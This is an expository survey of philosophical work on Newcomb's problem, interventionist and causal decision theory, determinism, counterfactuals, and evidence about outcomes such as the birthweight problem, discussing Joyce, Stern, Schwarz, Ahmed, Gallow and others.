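*Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007) answers that Jeffrey overlooked how closely an agent's beliefs about its available acts are tied to the immediate causes of those acts. By deliberating, an agent can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. For example, an observer who knows only that 70% of people take one box should expect the next person to do so with probability 0.7. The person deciding need not adopt that figure, because once she has made up her mind to take both, she has much better evidence about what she will do than any statistic. On this view, she is free to believe what she likes about her own act, and Newcomb's problem is a real decision and a counterexample to evidential decision theory.

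Michael Dummett, who defended one-boxing, reached a similar conclusion about freedom. J. L. Mackie had argued that if someone's character fixes both the choice and the prediction, it is idle to ask what it is reasonable for them to do. In a passage that Stern quotes, Dummett replied that the thought that the psychologist already knows the answer may fill him with despair, but "it will not help me to decide". The question would be idle only if trying made no difference, for instance if he believed that he would end up with both boxes even after deciding to take one. A chooser who will do whatever she decides, but does not yet know what she will decide, still has possibilities to rule out.

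Joyce and Dummett make a good case that predictable agents can decide, but neither shows that such agents' decisions are interventions. Joyce's chooser can make herself certain that she will take both boxes, but she should then also be fairly sure that the opaque box is empty.

### Where the predictor's mistakes come from

In "Decision and Intervention", a chapter of the same work, Stern argues that the answer depends on why the predictor is sometimes wrong, and that some predictors make intervention impossible.

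The clearest case is a predictor who is right in every possible situation. If a cause outside the model could influence the choice, it would make the choice differ from the prediction in some of those situations, so no such cause can exist. A long unbroken run of correct predictions would not establish this, because the predictor might have been capable of mistakes without making any.

An imperfect predictor can also rule out intervention. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and the other 5% is pure chance. Every choice, however the agent arrives at it, then has a 95% chance of matching the prediction. An agent who could intervene could change that figure, but by assumption nobody can. Or suppose the predictor fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The failures then have a cause other than the agent's deliberation.

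Stern recommends one-boxing in all three cases. The agent can do nothing to leave the population that the predictor predicts well, so the evidential calculation describes its prospects correctly. With a 95% predictor, the expected payoff is $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing.

With other predictors, a chooser can be unsure whether their decision is free of prior influences. Stern imagines 100 choosers, ten of whom temporarily have a kind of free will that no earlier state determines. None of the ten knows they have it. The predictor is right about everyone else and about half of the ten, so it is 95% accurate overall. A chooser who knows these facts should be 10% confident that their decision is an intervention. Neither Pearl's rule nor the evidential rule takes this 10% into account.

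### Averaging over the uncertainty

An obvious remedy is to calculate each option's value twice, once as an intervention and once as an ordinary act, and average the two results. Let c be the agent's credence that it is intervening, and let q again be the probability that the opaque box is full if it is. For a predictor who is 99% accurate about people who do not intervene, the values are:

One box: c × q × $1,000,000 + (1 − c) × $990,000

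Both boxes: c × (q × $1,000,000 + $1,000) + (1 − c) × $11,000

The terms with q cancel when one compares the options. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 if the agent is intervening and loses $979,000 if it is not, so one-boxing is better unless c is above 979/980, or about 0.999. Stern calculates nearly the same threshold, 899/900, for a predictor who is 95% accurate.

In the example with ten free choosers, c is only 0.1, and one-boxing beats two-boxing by $899,000, the same margin that the evidential calculation gives for a predictor that is 95% accurate. The predictor's overall record already includes its mistakes about the free choosers, so allowing for them separately doesn't change the result.

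The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. In the numerical version of the lesion story, smoking is better by 10 if the agent is intervening and worse by about 9.9 if it is not, so an agent who averages in this way should smoke if it is at least 50% confident that it is intervening. Uncertainty about intervening nearly always favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but in the lesion story it could favour either option.

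Stern rejects this averaging rule because it treats every failure to intervene as the same. He returns to Moriah and adds a second common cause:

ostracism ← Halloween obsession → yellowish skin ← iron deficiency → fatigue

Children who are weirdly obsessed with Halloween tend to have yellowish skin, and their classmates tend to ostracise them. Moriah does not want to be ostracised and does not know whether she has the obsession. If she has it, it may be part of the reason she wants to dye her skin, so she cannot be sure that she is intervening. She is still certain that her iron level does not influence her intention.

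Suppose that 10% of all children suffer from fatigue, but 40% of those with yellowish skin do, and that Moriah thinks there is a 50% chance that she is intervening. The averaging rule puts her chance of fatigue if she uses the dye at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. It should be 0.1, because she knows that her reasons for using the dye are unrelated to iron deficiency. To cover the possibility that she is not intervening, the rule conditions on yellowish skin, which is evidence about both of its causes, while Moriah's intention could be evidence about only one of them.

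### Stern's interventionist decision theory

Stern's replacement builds on a theory he had designed to address another weakness in Glymour and Meek's proposal. An agent unsure of the objective chances can find its intervention correlated with things it does not influence, even if it is certain that it is intervening.

Schwarz gives an example in which an agent is certain that smoking and cancer have a common cause, that smoking is harmless, and that its own decision is an intervention. The agent divides its credence equally between two hypotheses. On the first, the chance of intervening to smoke and the chance of cancer are both 0.9. On the second, both are 0.1. The two events are independent under each hypothesis, so the causal Markov condition holds. But a decision to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of cancer is therefore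 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 given an intervention to smoke, and 0.18 given an intervention to abstain.

With smoking worth 10 and cancer worth −100, as before, conditioning on the intervention gives smoking an expected value of −72 and abstaining −18. The agent would give up a harmless pleasure because of a correlation that it knows it cannot exploit. Stern later argued in *The Chances of Choices* that further constraints on the chances of genuine choices could rescue the proposal, but he first responded by changing the formula.

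Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, starts from Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which averages over hypotheses about how everything the agent cares about depends on its acts. Joyce had complained that people cannot think about hypotheses so detailed. Stern substitutes causal hypotheses, each consisting of a causal graph with a manageable number of variables and the chances that go with it. In Schwarz's more explicit notation, adapted to the symbols used above, the rule is to maximise

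U(a) = Σ P(K) Σ P(s | do(a), K) · u(a, s).

The outer sum runs over the causal hypotheses K and the inner sum over the states s. The weights P(K) do not depend on the act, so the agent never treats its choice as evidence about which hypothesis is true. In Schwarz's example, smoking is worth −80 on the first hypothesis and 0 on the second, and abstaining is worth −90 and −10, respectively. The averages are −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so the agent smokes.

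This formula still assumes that the agent intervenes. Stern drops that assumption by replacing do(a) with the intention to do a and letting each hypothesis specify what, if anything, causes the intention. Moriah considers one graph in which nothing in the model causes her intention to dye her skin, and another in which the Halloween obsession causes it. She gives no credence to a graph in which iron deficiency causes it. Her intention is therefore some evidence of ostracism but no evidence of fatigue, a result the averaging rule got wrong.

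Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, describes the result as a hybrid of evidential and causal decision theory. The agent treats its intention as evidence about things outside its control within each causal hypothesis, as an evidential decision theorist would, but ignores such evidence across hypotheses, as a causal decision theorist would.

Stern supports the revised rule with a case by Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. It wants psychopaths dead, but only if it is not one itself, and it believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Most philosophers think that it should not press. An agent that regards itself as intervening would press if it thought it was unlikely to be a psychopath, because the intervention would give no evidence of whether it is one. Under Stern's rule, the intention to press is strong evidence of psychopathy,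 so the agent does not press. Stern expects the same verdict if 1% of those who press do so out of pure free will.

Stern's rule gives a less popular answer in the smoking lesion case. Nearly everyone who discusses it thinks the agent should smoke, including many evidential decision theorists, who argue that an agent aware of its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more from the act. Under Stern's rule, an agent who suspects that its genes influence its intentions may have to abstain. Stern accepts this, arguing that choosing to smoke does raise the probability of cancer if the agent is not intervening.

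The two examples are less alike than this defence requires. Pressing the button kills the agent if it is a psychopath, whereas smoking harms nobody in the lesion world. One can therefore think that the agent should worry about what pressing reveals, because it is evidence about what pressing would do, and still think that the agent should smoke.

### Robots and muscle twitches

Schwarz makes two objections to any theory that treats choosing as intervening, the first being that an agent may have no interventions available to it. A predictor can be fallible because the choice is partly independent of the agent's earlier state, or because the predictor sees that state imperfectly. In the second case, the earlier state may fully determine the choice, and the mistakes come from misleading evidence, much as they come from air pressure in Stern's example. Then no cause from outside the model acts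 on the choice. Schwarz points out that hardly anyone thinks robots make choices free of prior causes, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to program artificial agents.

Stern and Schwarz thus agree that agents can decide without intervening. Stern holds that such agents should take account of what their intentions reveal about their circumstances, while Schwarz takes the example to show that a decision theory should not require interventions.

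His second objection is that some interventions are not choices. Suppose an agent can be made to take one box either by its general disposition or by random electromagnetic fluctuations in its muscles. The fluctuations are independent of the disposition, so they break the correlation between the act and the prediction, and they meet the technical definition of an intervention. An agent who conditioned on an intervention to take one box would be asking what to expect if its muscles happened to twitch that way. But it does not control the twitches, and its beliefs and desires do not influence them.

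Stern's requirement that the intervening cause be the agent's own intention excludes the twitches. It does not help with the robot, whose intentions come from the same program that the predictor examined. Adding the requirement therefore answers the second objection but makes the first harder to avoid.

Schwarz at first proposed keeping Stern's causal hypotheses but dropping the interventions. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is certainly empty on one hypothesis and certainly full on another. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more on either hypothesis, so the agent can condition on its ordinary act within each one and still choose both boxes.

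Schwarz withdrew the suggestion after a conversation with Stern. He explains in *IDT again* that standard causal models obey an axiom called minimality, which excludes unnecessary arrows. If the box is certain to be full, the prediction makes no difference to the probability of its contents, so the arrow from the prediction to the box is unnecessary. To keep the arrow, a modeller who knows the predictor's success rate needs a single hypothesis that covers both full and empty boxes. Within that hypothesis, the agent's decision can hardly be an outside cause, because the agent should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever the agent decides. Schwarz concludes that even Stern's theory recommends acting on a spurious correlation in Newcomb's problem.

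This is a problem for theories that rely on standard causal models, not for causal decision theory in general. Lewis's hypotheses do not have to satisfy minimality, so he can treat the opaque box being full and its being empty as separate hypotheses and recommend taking both boxes.

### Do the two camps disagree about choice?

Lewis's theory also creates a difficulty for Glymour and Meek's account of the dispute. Gallow objects that they have shown only that an evidential decision theorist's advice depends on whether the agent is predictable. Causal decision theorists generally recommend taking both boxes either way, although one of them, Wolfgang Spohn, favours taking only one.

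Both sides can agree that nobody intervenes against Stern's perfect predictor. Someone who follows Lewis will still take both boxes, because the extra $1,000 is there whatever the predictor foresaw, and an evidential decision theorist will still take one. If both also agree with Dummett that the chooser has a decision to make, they agree about the causal facts and what deciding involves, but disagree about which facts should guide the decision.

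Glymour and Meek's diagnosis fits Pearl much better. He ties rational choice to intervention, so he can recommend two-boxing only to someone whose choice counts as an intervention. If the predictor is perfect, he would have to say that the chooser has no real decision to make. His disagreement with a one-boxer would then be about the nature of choice, as Glymour and Meek suggest.

### Intervention as part of the question

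Hitchcock offers a way to use interventions without claiming that agents are free of prior influences. He defends what he calls causal decision metatheory. In Stern's summary, anyone who considers a decision problem should use a causal model to make explicit the causal structure they assume and the question they are asking. An intervention can then be part of the question. One can ask what to expect of an agent who takes both boxes, or what would follow if something set the act to "both boxes" and left everything else unchanged. The second question is about the freed agent, but a theorist can ask it about an actual agent even if all of that agent's decisions have prior causes.

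This reading meets Schwarz's objections fairly well. A robot's designer can ask what would follow from each possible output even though the program determines which one the robot will produce. Muscle twitches are no longer a problem either, because the question is about the act's consequences, and twitches are only one of many ways the act could come about. The agent also doesn't need to be 99.9% confident that it is an exception to the predictor's record.

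Explicit models would also prevent some disputes in which people are discussing different problems. In three of Stern's examples the predictor is "95% accurate", but its mistakes come from pure chance in one, air pressure in another and free will in the third, so the causal graphs differ. Gallow finds that contributors to a single volume of essays use "Newcomb's problem" for different problems. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that the chooser should regard the decision as a cause of the earlier prediction. Joyce's definition of Newcomb's problem excludes this, and it also excludes agents who believe that their choice may be unpredictable.

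Stating both questions leaves open which one an agent should ask when deciding. Hitchcock's approach does not require believing that real decisions are interventions, but the causal decision theorist still has to explain why an agent who is subject to prior influences should be guided by what would happen to an agent who is free of them.

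## How the agent could have acted otherwise under deterministic laws

In asking about the freed agent, Hitchcock supposes that something sets the act without changing anything else. Deterministic laws make it doubtful that this is possible. Laws are deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey them and match at one time match at all times. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the state of the universe ten million years ago together fix what every agent does today. For an agent to have acted otherwise, the past or the laws would have to have been different.

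Causal graphs hide this problem because they contain only a few variables. The lesion graph, for example, has no variable for the laws of physics or the positions of atoms in the early universe, yet at least one of these must differ if the freed agent acts differently.

### Same laws, same past, different act

Philosophers usually discuss the problem in terms of counterfactual conditionals, sentences of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened". Their truth depends on what the speaker holds fixed. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* gives the example of two people on a tall building with no safety net. One tells the other, "If you jumped, you would die." The other answers that he has no death wish, so if he jumped there would be a net and he would live. The warning holds fixed that there is no net, while the answer holds his desires fixed and changes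 what came before the jump. Causal theories of choice need conditionals like the warning, which Gallow calls causal counterfactuals. They hold fixed whatever the act does not influence.

A choice seems to influence neither the laws of nature nor the origin of the universe, so both of these conditionals look true:

- Had you chosen differently, no law of nature would have been broken.
- Had you chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.

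Suppose you raise your hand, and the initial conditions and deterministic laws necessitate that you do. Consider two conditionals: if you had not raised your hand, the initial conditions would have been the same, and if you had not raised it, the laws would have been the same. Standard theories of counterfactuals rule out accepting both, because they include a closure principle: if two things would have been true, then anything they jointly necessitate would also have been true. By closure, the two conditionals imply that you would have raised your hand even if you had not raised it. The same argument applies to any other fact, so nothing would have been different.

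If nothing depended on what we choose, as some people who think determinism rules out free choice may accept, every option would have the same expected value. Gallow adds that we would lose the many scientific explanations that cite how one thing depends on another. Standard theories must therefore reject one of the conditionals. Saying only that a law *might* have been broken, or that the initial conditions *might* have been different, does not help much, since our choices seem to have no influence over that either.

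### A small miracle or a different past

Lewis rejects the conditional about the laws. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* illustrates Lewis's account with Richard Nixon standing at a washing machine. Suppose Nixon does not press the button. To work out what would have happened if he had, Lewis considers worlds that match the actual one exactly until shortly before the moment in question. Then a small "miracle" occurs, perhaps the firing of a neuron in Nixon's brain that did not fire in the actual world. Nixon presses the button, events follow the actual laws from then on, and an hour later his clothes are ready.

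Lewis's freed agent shares the actual agent's history until the last few moments, then departs from it through one local violation of the actual laws. This is much like replacing a single structural equation. The drawback is that whenever someone could have acted otherwise, a law of nature would have been broken if they had. Gallow objects that, on this view, even choosing not to read his paper would have had profound implications for fundamental physics.

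Cian Dorr rejects the conditional about the initial conditions instead. His freed agent obeys the actual laws but has a slightly different past, all the way back to the beginning of the universe. The differences are microscopic, so a freed smoker can still have the actual smoker's genes and upbringing. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) report Dorr's argument that it is less absurd to let the arrangement of atoms in the distant past vary than to let the laws vary, because people spend their lives trying to discover the laws but hardly anyone tries to discover exactly how those atoms were arranged. Williamson and Sandgren still consider it a drawback to say that the initial state of the universe would have been different if someone had dropped a cup.

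The two accounts usually imply the same advice, because few agents care about atoms in the distant past or tiny violations of physical law. Ahmed devised two bets for agents who do care about them.

### Betting on the past

Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that Suzie takes Bet 2. Suzie believes in determinism and also believes that she is free to take either bet, at least in the sense that she should be able to use decision theory to guide her choice.

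On Lewis's account, the world would have been in the same state on that distant Christmas Day whichever bet Suzie took. If her probability for P is p, Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, so causal decision theory recommends it, even though Suzie is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and certain to win $1 if she takes Bet 2. She knows that P is false if she takes Bet 1, because the past determined her to take it, and that P is true if she takes Bet 2.

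On Dorr's account, by contrast, Suzie should take Bet 2. If she took Bet 2, the past would have made her take it, and she would win $1. If she took Bet 1, the past would not have made her take Bet 2, and she would lose $1. Evidential decision theory also recommends Bet 2.

Ahmed tried the case out in philosophy seminars and pubs, and everyone preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that their theory did not really recommend Bet 1. He adds that a bookmaker could keep taking a dollar at a time from anyone who followed the advice to take Bet 1.

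A causal decision theorist can point out that the bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where many people are content to take both boxes and end up with less. Ahmed replies that only a "space cadet", a term he takes from Jeffrey, would believe in such a predictor, while some of his best friends are determinists who believe in free choice. Not everyone shares Ahmed's intuition. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz leans towards Bet 1 and thinks the serious challenge comes from Ahmed's other case.

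### Betting on the laws

A scientist is finishing a paper on whether a system of deterministic laws, L, governs the universe. The evidence for L is excellent, and the scientist's credence in L is just short of 1. The paper's conclusion must either endorse L or deny it. The scientist cares only about the truth, so being right has a utility of 1 and being wrong 0. Obviously the scientist should endorse L.

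On Lewis's account, denying L seems at least as good as endorsing it. Suppose L is true and the scientist endorses it. If the scientist had denied it, a small miracle would have made L false, so the denial would have been right too. Suppose instead that L is true and the scientist denies it. Endorsing it would have required a miracle, which would have made L false and the endorsement wrong. Williamson and Sandgren set out the full argument, which also covers the possibility that L is false. Whenever endorsing L would be right, denying it would be right too, so denial is at least as likely to succeed. Causal decision theory therefore permits denying L, however strong the evidence for it.

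Dorr's account holds the laws fixed, so it implies that the scientist should endorse L. It thus gives the popular answer to both of Ahmed's cases. But Williamson and Sandgren show that a similar case about the past causes trouble for the account. Their scientist is convinced of determinism and has to endorse or deny the claim that the universe was once in a particular state, H. The scientist's credence in that claim is again just short of 1. If the scientist endorses H and is right, Dorr has to say that the past would have been different if the scientist had denied it, so the denial would have been right too. The theory therefore permits betting against well-supported history. Williamson and Sandgren argue that even if Dorr has described ordinary speech correctly, that is "cold comfort" to somebody who loses money by relying on it.

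In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) turns the case about the laws into a dilemma. He argues that a theory that evaluates acts by supposing that the agent performs them cannot require both that a person confident of a deterministic theory endorse it when asked and that a person in Newcomb's problem always take both boxes. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends causal decision theory by treating laws as predictors. Her defence relies on the fact that an option's causal value can change as the agent becomes more confident of taking it.

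### Combinations that cannot happen

Toby Solomon's "predetermination problem" arises in Newcomb's problem, without any unusual bets, as soon as the chooser suspects that the past and the laws have already determined her choice. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.2 to the state "the opaque box is full and I am predetermined to take both boxes". To evaluate one-boxing, she needs to know the utility of taking one box in that state. But she cannot take one box in that state, so the utility seems to be undefined.

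She can't ignore this state, because the argument for two-boxing keeps each state's probability the same whichever act she is evaluating. One-boxing in this state therefore has a weight of 0.2 and an undefined utility, so the expected utility of one-boxing is undefined. The expected utility of two-boxing is also undefined if she might be predetermined to take one box. In *causal decision theory and determinism*, Pruss (2010) argued similarly that, under determinism, a causal decision theorist tries to estimate two values, one of which is undefined. He concluded that an agent who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate.

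Solomon sees three possible solutions, but each has a drawback. The chooser could assume while deciding that nothing has predetermined her choice, whatever her evidence. She could instead give impossible combinations no weight, but if she then scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion, she may have to take one box. For example, a chooser certain of predetermination would evaluate one-boxing only in states that predetermine it, and in most of those the box is full. Finally, she could assign a utility to the impossible combination by asking what she would receive if a miracle let her take one box. She could then complete the calculation, but by the same method, Suzie should take Bet 1.

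### Is there a decision to make?

Jordan Howard Sobel and Joyce deny that agents like Suzie face a real decision. If they are right, causal decision theory does not give these agents bad advice. Sobel argues that such an agent cannot consistently think that both acts are open. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that this argument would apply to every choice if determinism is true, so a determinist could never decide anything.

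Joyce's version depends on how the agent describes the states. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which leave both acts possible even if determinism is true. Suzie cannot leave out what the past determines, because her winnings depend on it. Once she includes it, each state allows only one act, and Joyce says that she is then doing an epistemic exercise rather than making a choice.

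Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which each state rules out only one of three options. The first option pays $100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the others. The other two options pay $10 in every state that permits them. The agent has two available options in every state, so Joyce and Sobel should agree that the agent faces a decision. Choosing the first option in the hope of $100 would clearly be foolish, but standard causal decision theory recommends it if the agent is confident enough of the state that rules it out.

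Ahmed argues that giving up determinism would not remove the difficulty either. Suppose a past state Q holds for 20% of people who take a first bet and 80% of people who take a second. The first bet wins $3 if Q holds and loses $1 if it does not, while the second wins $1 if Q holds and loses $3 if it does not. People who take the first bet lose 20 cents on average, and people who take the second gain 20 cents. Causal decision theory still recommends the first bet because it pays $2 more whether or not Q holds. Most people's intuitions are probably weaker here than in Suzie's case, since this is very close to an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

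### A causal theory that respects the laws

Williamson and Sandgren want a causal theory that can advise people who believe in determinism. To deal with the bet on the laws, they look for a way to hold L fixed whatever the scientist writes. One proposal, based on work by Daniel Nolan, uses impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things could not be. The closest world in which the scientist acts otherwise has the actual laws and the actual past, but the scientist does not perform the act they determine. Apart from this one local impossibility, that world is as much like a possible world as it can be. The scientist is then right to endorse L if and only if L is true.

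This proposal keeps both the laws and the past fixed, which makes the freed agent impossible. Schwarz had suggested something similar in a 2014 blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*, but worried about how to assign values to contradictory outcomes. Williamson and Sandgren value an impossible world by the outcomes that hold in it.

For readers who distrust impossible worlds, Williamson and Sandgren offer a different interpretation of the bet. A scientist who endorses L is making a claim about the actual world. If the scientist had denied L, a miracle would have occurred in some other possible world, but L would still have been true of the actual one. The truth of the claim therefore does not vary with the act, and causal decision theory recommends endorsing it. If the bet is instead taken to concern whichever world would have resulted from the act, they deny that it is a coherent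 decision problem.

Under both proposals, causal decision theory gives sensible recommendations about the bet on the laws but still recommends that Suzie take Bet 1, because P has the same truth value whatever she does and Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false. The revised theory can also go wrong about the laws. A physicist friend might tell the scientist that L, if true, determines that the scientist will deny it. The theory would still recommend endorsing L, although the scientist would then know that nobody in this position can endorse L and be right.

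Sandgren and Williamson therefore add a rule, which they call selective causal decision theory. Before calculating expected utility, the agent discards every outcome that it knows would violate the actual laws. Using K for Lewis's hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts, the rule is to maximise

U(a) = Σ P(K | not D) · u(a, K),

where D says that one of the hypotheses under which act a would violate the laws is true. Suzie knows that she cannot lawfully take Bet 1 when P is true or Bet 2 when P is false. This leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2.

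In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, the chooser does not know that any particular outcome would violate a law, so she discards no outcomes and takes both boxes. But if she learned that the laws made it impossible for the predictor to be wrong, she would have to discard the outcomes in which it errs, leaving $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon accepts that the rule handles Ahmed's examples but doubts that it can recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem.

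Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure an agent must be before discarding an outcome. Suppose Suzie were only 99% confident that the past determines her act as Billy describes. A rule that requires certainty would keep all four outcomes and recommend Bet 1, while a rule with a lower threshold would discard two of them and recommend Bet 2. Under the first rule, the slightest doubt about determinism would turn Suzie's certain gain into an almost certain loss, which is hard to accept for anyone who thought the original verdict was wrong.

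In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Kment builds a similar restriction into the evaluation of acts. An agent should ask how likely a good outcome is in possible worlds where it performs the act and every fact its decision does not affect is the same as in the actual world. It should also assume the act is compatible with those facts. If Suzie assumes this about taking Bet 1, she must conclude that P is false and that she would lose $1.

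### Keeping both conditionals

Gallow would rather give up closure than either conditional. On his view, a causal counterfactual is true if it holds in a correct causal model after an intervention on the act. He illustrates this with bets adapted from Ahmed's. An agent is certain that there are no miracles and can choose between these bets:

| | There is no miracle | There is a miracle |
|---|---|---|
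| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Suppose bet a pays $10 if no miracle occurs and nothing if one does, while bet b pays $1 if no miracle occurs and $11 if one does. On Lewis's account, choosing the other bet would have required a miracle, so an agent who takes bet a would have received $11 from bet b, and an agent who takes bet b would have received nothing from bet a. Bet b is $1 better either way, so causal decision theory recommends it to someone certain that there are no miracles. In Gallow's model, the winnings depend on the bet and on whether a miracle occurs, but the bet does not influence whether a miracle occurs. There would therefore still be no miracle if the agent changed bets, so the agent should take bet a and receive $10. If the bets concern the initial conditions instead of miracles, Dorr's account goes wrong in the same way, and Gallow's model again favours bet a.

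Gallow needs to show that his graph is right to omit the arrow. He proposes that an act influences a fact only if the act settles that fact across all the nearby ways of performing it. His example is the birth of Jesus and the Defenestration of Prague in 1618, when Protestants threw Catholic officials out of a castle window. Without Jesus there would have been no Catholic Church and no defenestration. But Jesus could easily have been born in slightly different ways, many of which would have led to a very different history, so his birth did not by itself determine the defenestration.

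The same test shows that the agent's choice of bet has no influence on whether a miracle occurs. In the actual world, the agent takes bet a without a miracle. On Lewis's account of which worlds are nearby, the other nearby worlds in which the agent takes bet a do contain miracles, so taking it does not settle whether one occurs. On Dorr's account, no nearby world contains a miracle, whichever bet the agent takes. A parallel argument shows that the choice has no influence on the exact initial conditions.

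Closure fails because Gallow requires the variables in a model to be distinct, meaning that every combination of their values must be possible. A single model of the act, the laws and the initial conditions would have to allow a different act with the same laws and initial conditions, which determinism makes impossible. Gallow's theory therefore supports each conditional on its own but doesn't determine whether both consequents would have been true together.

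Betting on the Laws should get the answer most people want, because the scientist's choice has no influence on L. Suzie's original bet is harder. P specifies only that the past was of a kind that leads to Bet 2, not an exact past state. If the nearby worlds are Lewis's, they all share the actual past, so Suzie does not influence P and Bet 1 is again better by $9. If they are Dorr's, P is true in every nearby world where she takes Bet 2 and false in every one where she takes Bet 1. She then passes Gallow's test for influencing P and should take Bet 2, but only because she counts as influencing something settled ten million years before Christ. Gallow's solution to the adapted bets works with either kind of nearby world, but the advice to Suzie depends on which kind we use.

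Gallow also considers an agent who is certain that there are no miracles and that the initial conditions were of a particular kind, and who is offered a bet on the conjunction. His theory gives no answer about what the agent should do, and he thinks the answer is unclear because two facts can each be outside someone's control while their conjunction is not. Suppose you leave a coin unflipped. You could not have made it land heads, nor could you have made it land tails, but you could have made it land one way or the other by flipping it. So you do control whether it lands neither heads nor tails. The example refutes the principle that control over a conjunction requires control over one of its parts, but it gives little reason to think that anyone controls whether the laws and the initial conditions are both as they actually are.

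### Is the theory about causes or counterfactuals?

The argument so far has assumed that the right question for causal decision theory is what would happen if the agent acted differently. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, defends asking this question but denies that it is about causation. He thinks counterfactual decision theory is distinct from causal decision theory and better. One of his reasons is that an act can cause a good outcome that would have occurred anyway.

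An act can cause an outcome that would have happened without it, as in a case that Ahmed mentions in a footnote. An assassin knows that an equally skilled backup will shoot if and only if he does not. If he shoots, he causes the victim's death, but the victim would have died anyway. A theory that counts what each act causes would treat the death as a consequence of shooting only. But the victim dies whether or not the assassin shoots, so a theory based on what would happen treats the death as irrelevant to the choice. Ahmed also thinks that a decision maker should ignore this kind of causal difference.

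In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow replies that Hedden's theory is the most popular version of causal decision theory, not a rival to it. Hedden uses Stalnaker's formula, which weights outcomes by the probabilities of counterfactuals. Allan Gibbard and William Harper also defended this formula. Lewis built his hypotheses out of counterfactuals about chances. Brian Skyrms preferred to describe the factors outside the agent's influence directly, but accepted a counterfactual version of his theory. Joyce wrote that to evaluate an act is to ask "what would happen were it to be done".

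According to Gallow, these theorists disagree mainly about how much the counterfactuals determine. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. The simplest formula gives both sentences a probability of zero, so it values this terrible bet at zero and permits you to take it. Lewis avoids this mistake by using the chances that heads and tails would have.

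The historical evidence supports Gallow's view of what the founders meant. But he also notes that Skyrms and the interventionists do not rely on ordinary English counterfactuals. They stipulate that their conditionals hold fixed everything except the choice and what it influences, so a theorist who uses these conditionals needs to know what influences what before evaluating an act. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept Dorr's account of how people talk without using it to give advice. The theorist still has to say what the stipulation means for Suzie. Her choice influences neither the past nor the laws, so the stipulation holds both fixed, but no possible world with the same past and laws is one in which she acts differently.

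## When the agent already has evidence about the outcome

To evaluate an act, causal theorists hold fixed whatever the act does not influence. But an agent may also know something about what the act does influence. A crystal ball might show a pregnant woman, before she decides whether to smoke, that her baby will be underweight. If she adds this foreknowledge to the actual model, it describes the baby she will have given what she is in fact going to do. If she adds it to the intervened model, it describes the baby she will have under each option she considers. The two readings can lead to opposite advice.

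Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes Lewis as having "no firm views" on such cases and finding them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Stern thinks a decision theory should cover them anyway, partly because real people trust psychics and people with mistaken beliefs also need advice.

### How a common effect links its causes

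The difficulty comes from colliders. A collider is a variable on a path with arrows pointing into it from both neighbours, which makes it their common effect. Two independent causes become correlated once someone knows their common effect.

In Stern's example, Fiona eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers:

lunch → illness ← dinner

Suppose lunch and dinner each have an independent 10% chance of containing bad food. Bad food always makes her ill, and nothing else does. Before she knows whether she is ill, learning that lunch was safe doesn't change the probability that dinner was bad. Once she knows she is ill, that probability is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If she then learns that lunch was safe, it rises to 100%, although lunch had no effect on dinner.

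The causal Markov condition permits this correlation. It makes an intervention independent of everything the act does not influence, but only while the agent has no evidence about the intervention's effects.

Evidence about a collider does no harm if the collider is not an effect of the act. On the planet where Stern's character Muggsy lives, two genes make people short. One of them also causes lung cancer, and the other also disposes people to smoke:

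cancer ← cancer gene → shortness ← smoking gene → smoking

Muggsy knows that he is short, would find smoking unpleasant and would hate to get cancer. For the actual Muggsy, smoking is evidence of the smoking gene, which would explain his height and make the cancer gene less likely. Evidential decision theory can therefore recommend that he smoke for his health. But intervening to smoke provides no evidence about either gene, so Muggsy should abstain. Glymour and Meek's proposal to condition on the intervention gives the causal answer here because smoking has no effect on Muggsy's height.

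### The Birthweight Problem

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes a case in which that proposal fails. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low weight, and so can a more dangerous genetic condition:

smoking → low weight ← gene

Among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoked therefore do better. The same pattern exists among real babies, and researchers call it the birthweight paradox. The woman would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she take it up?

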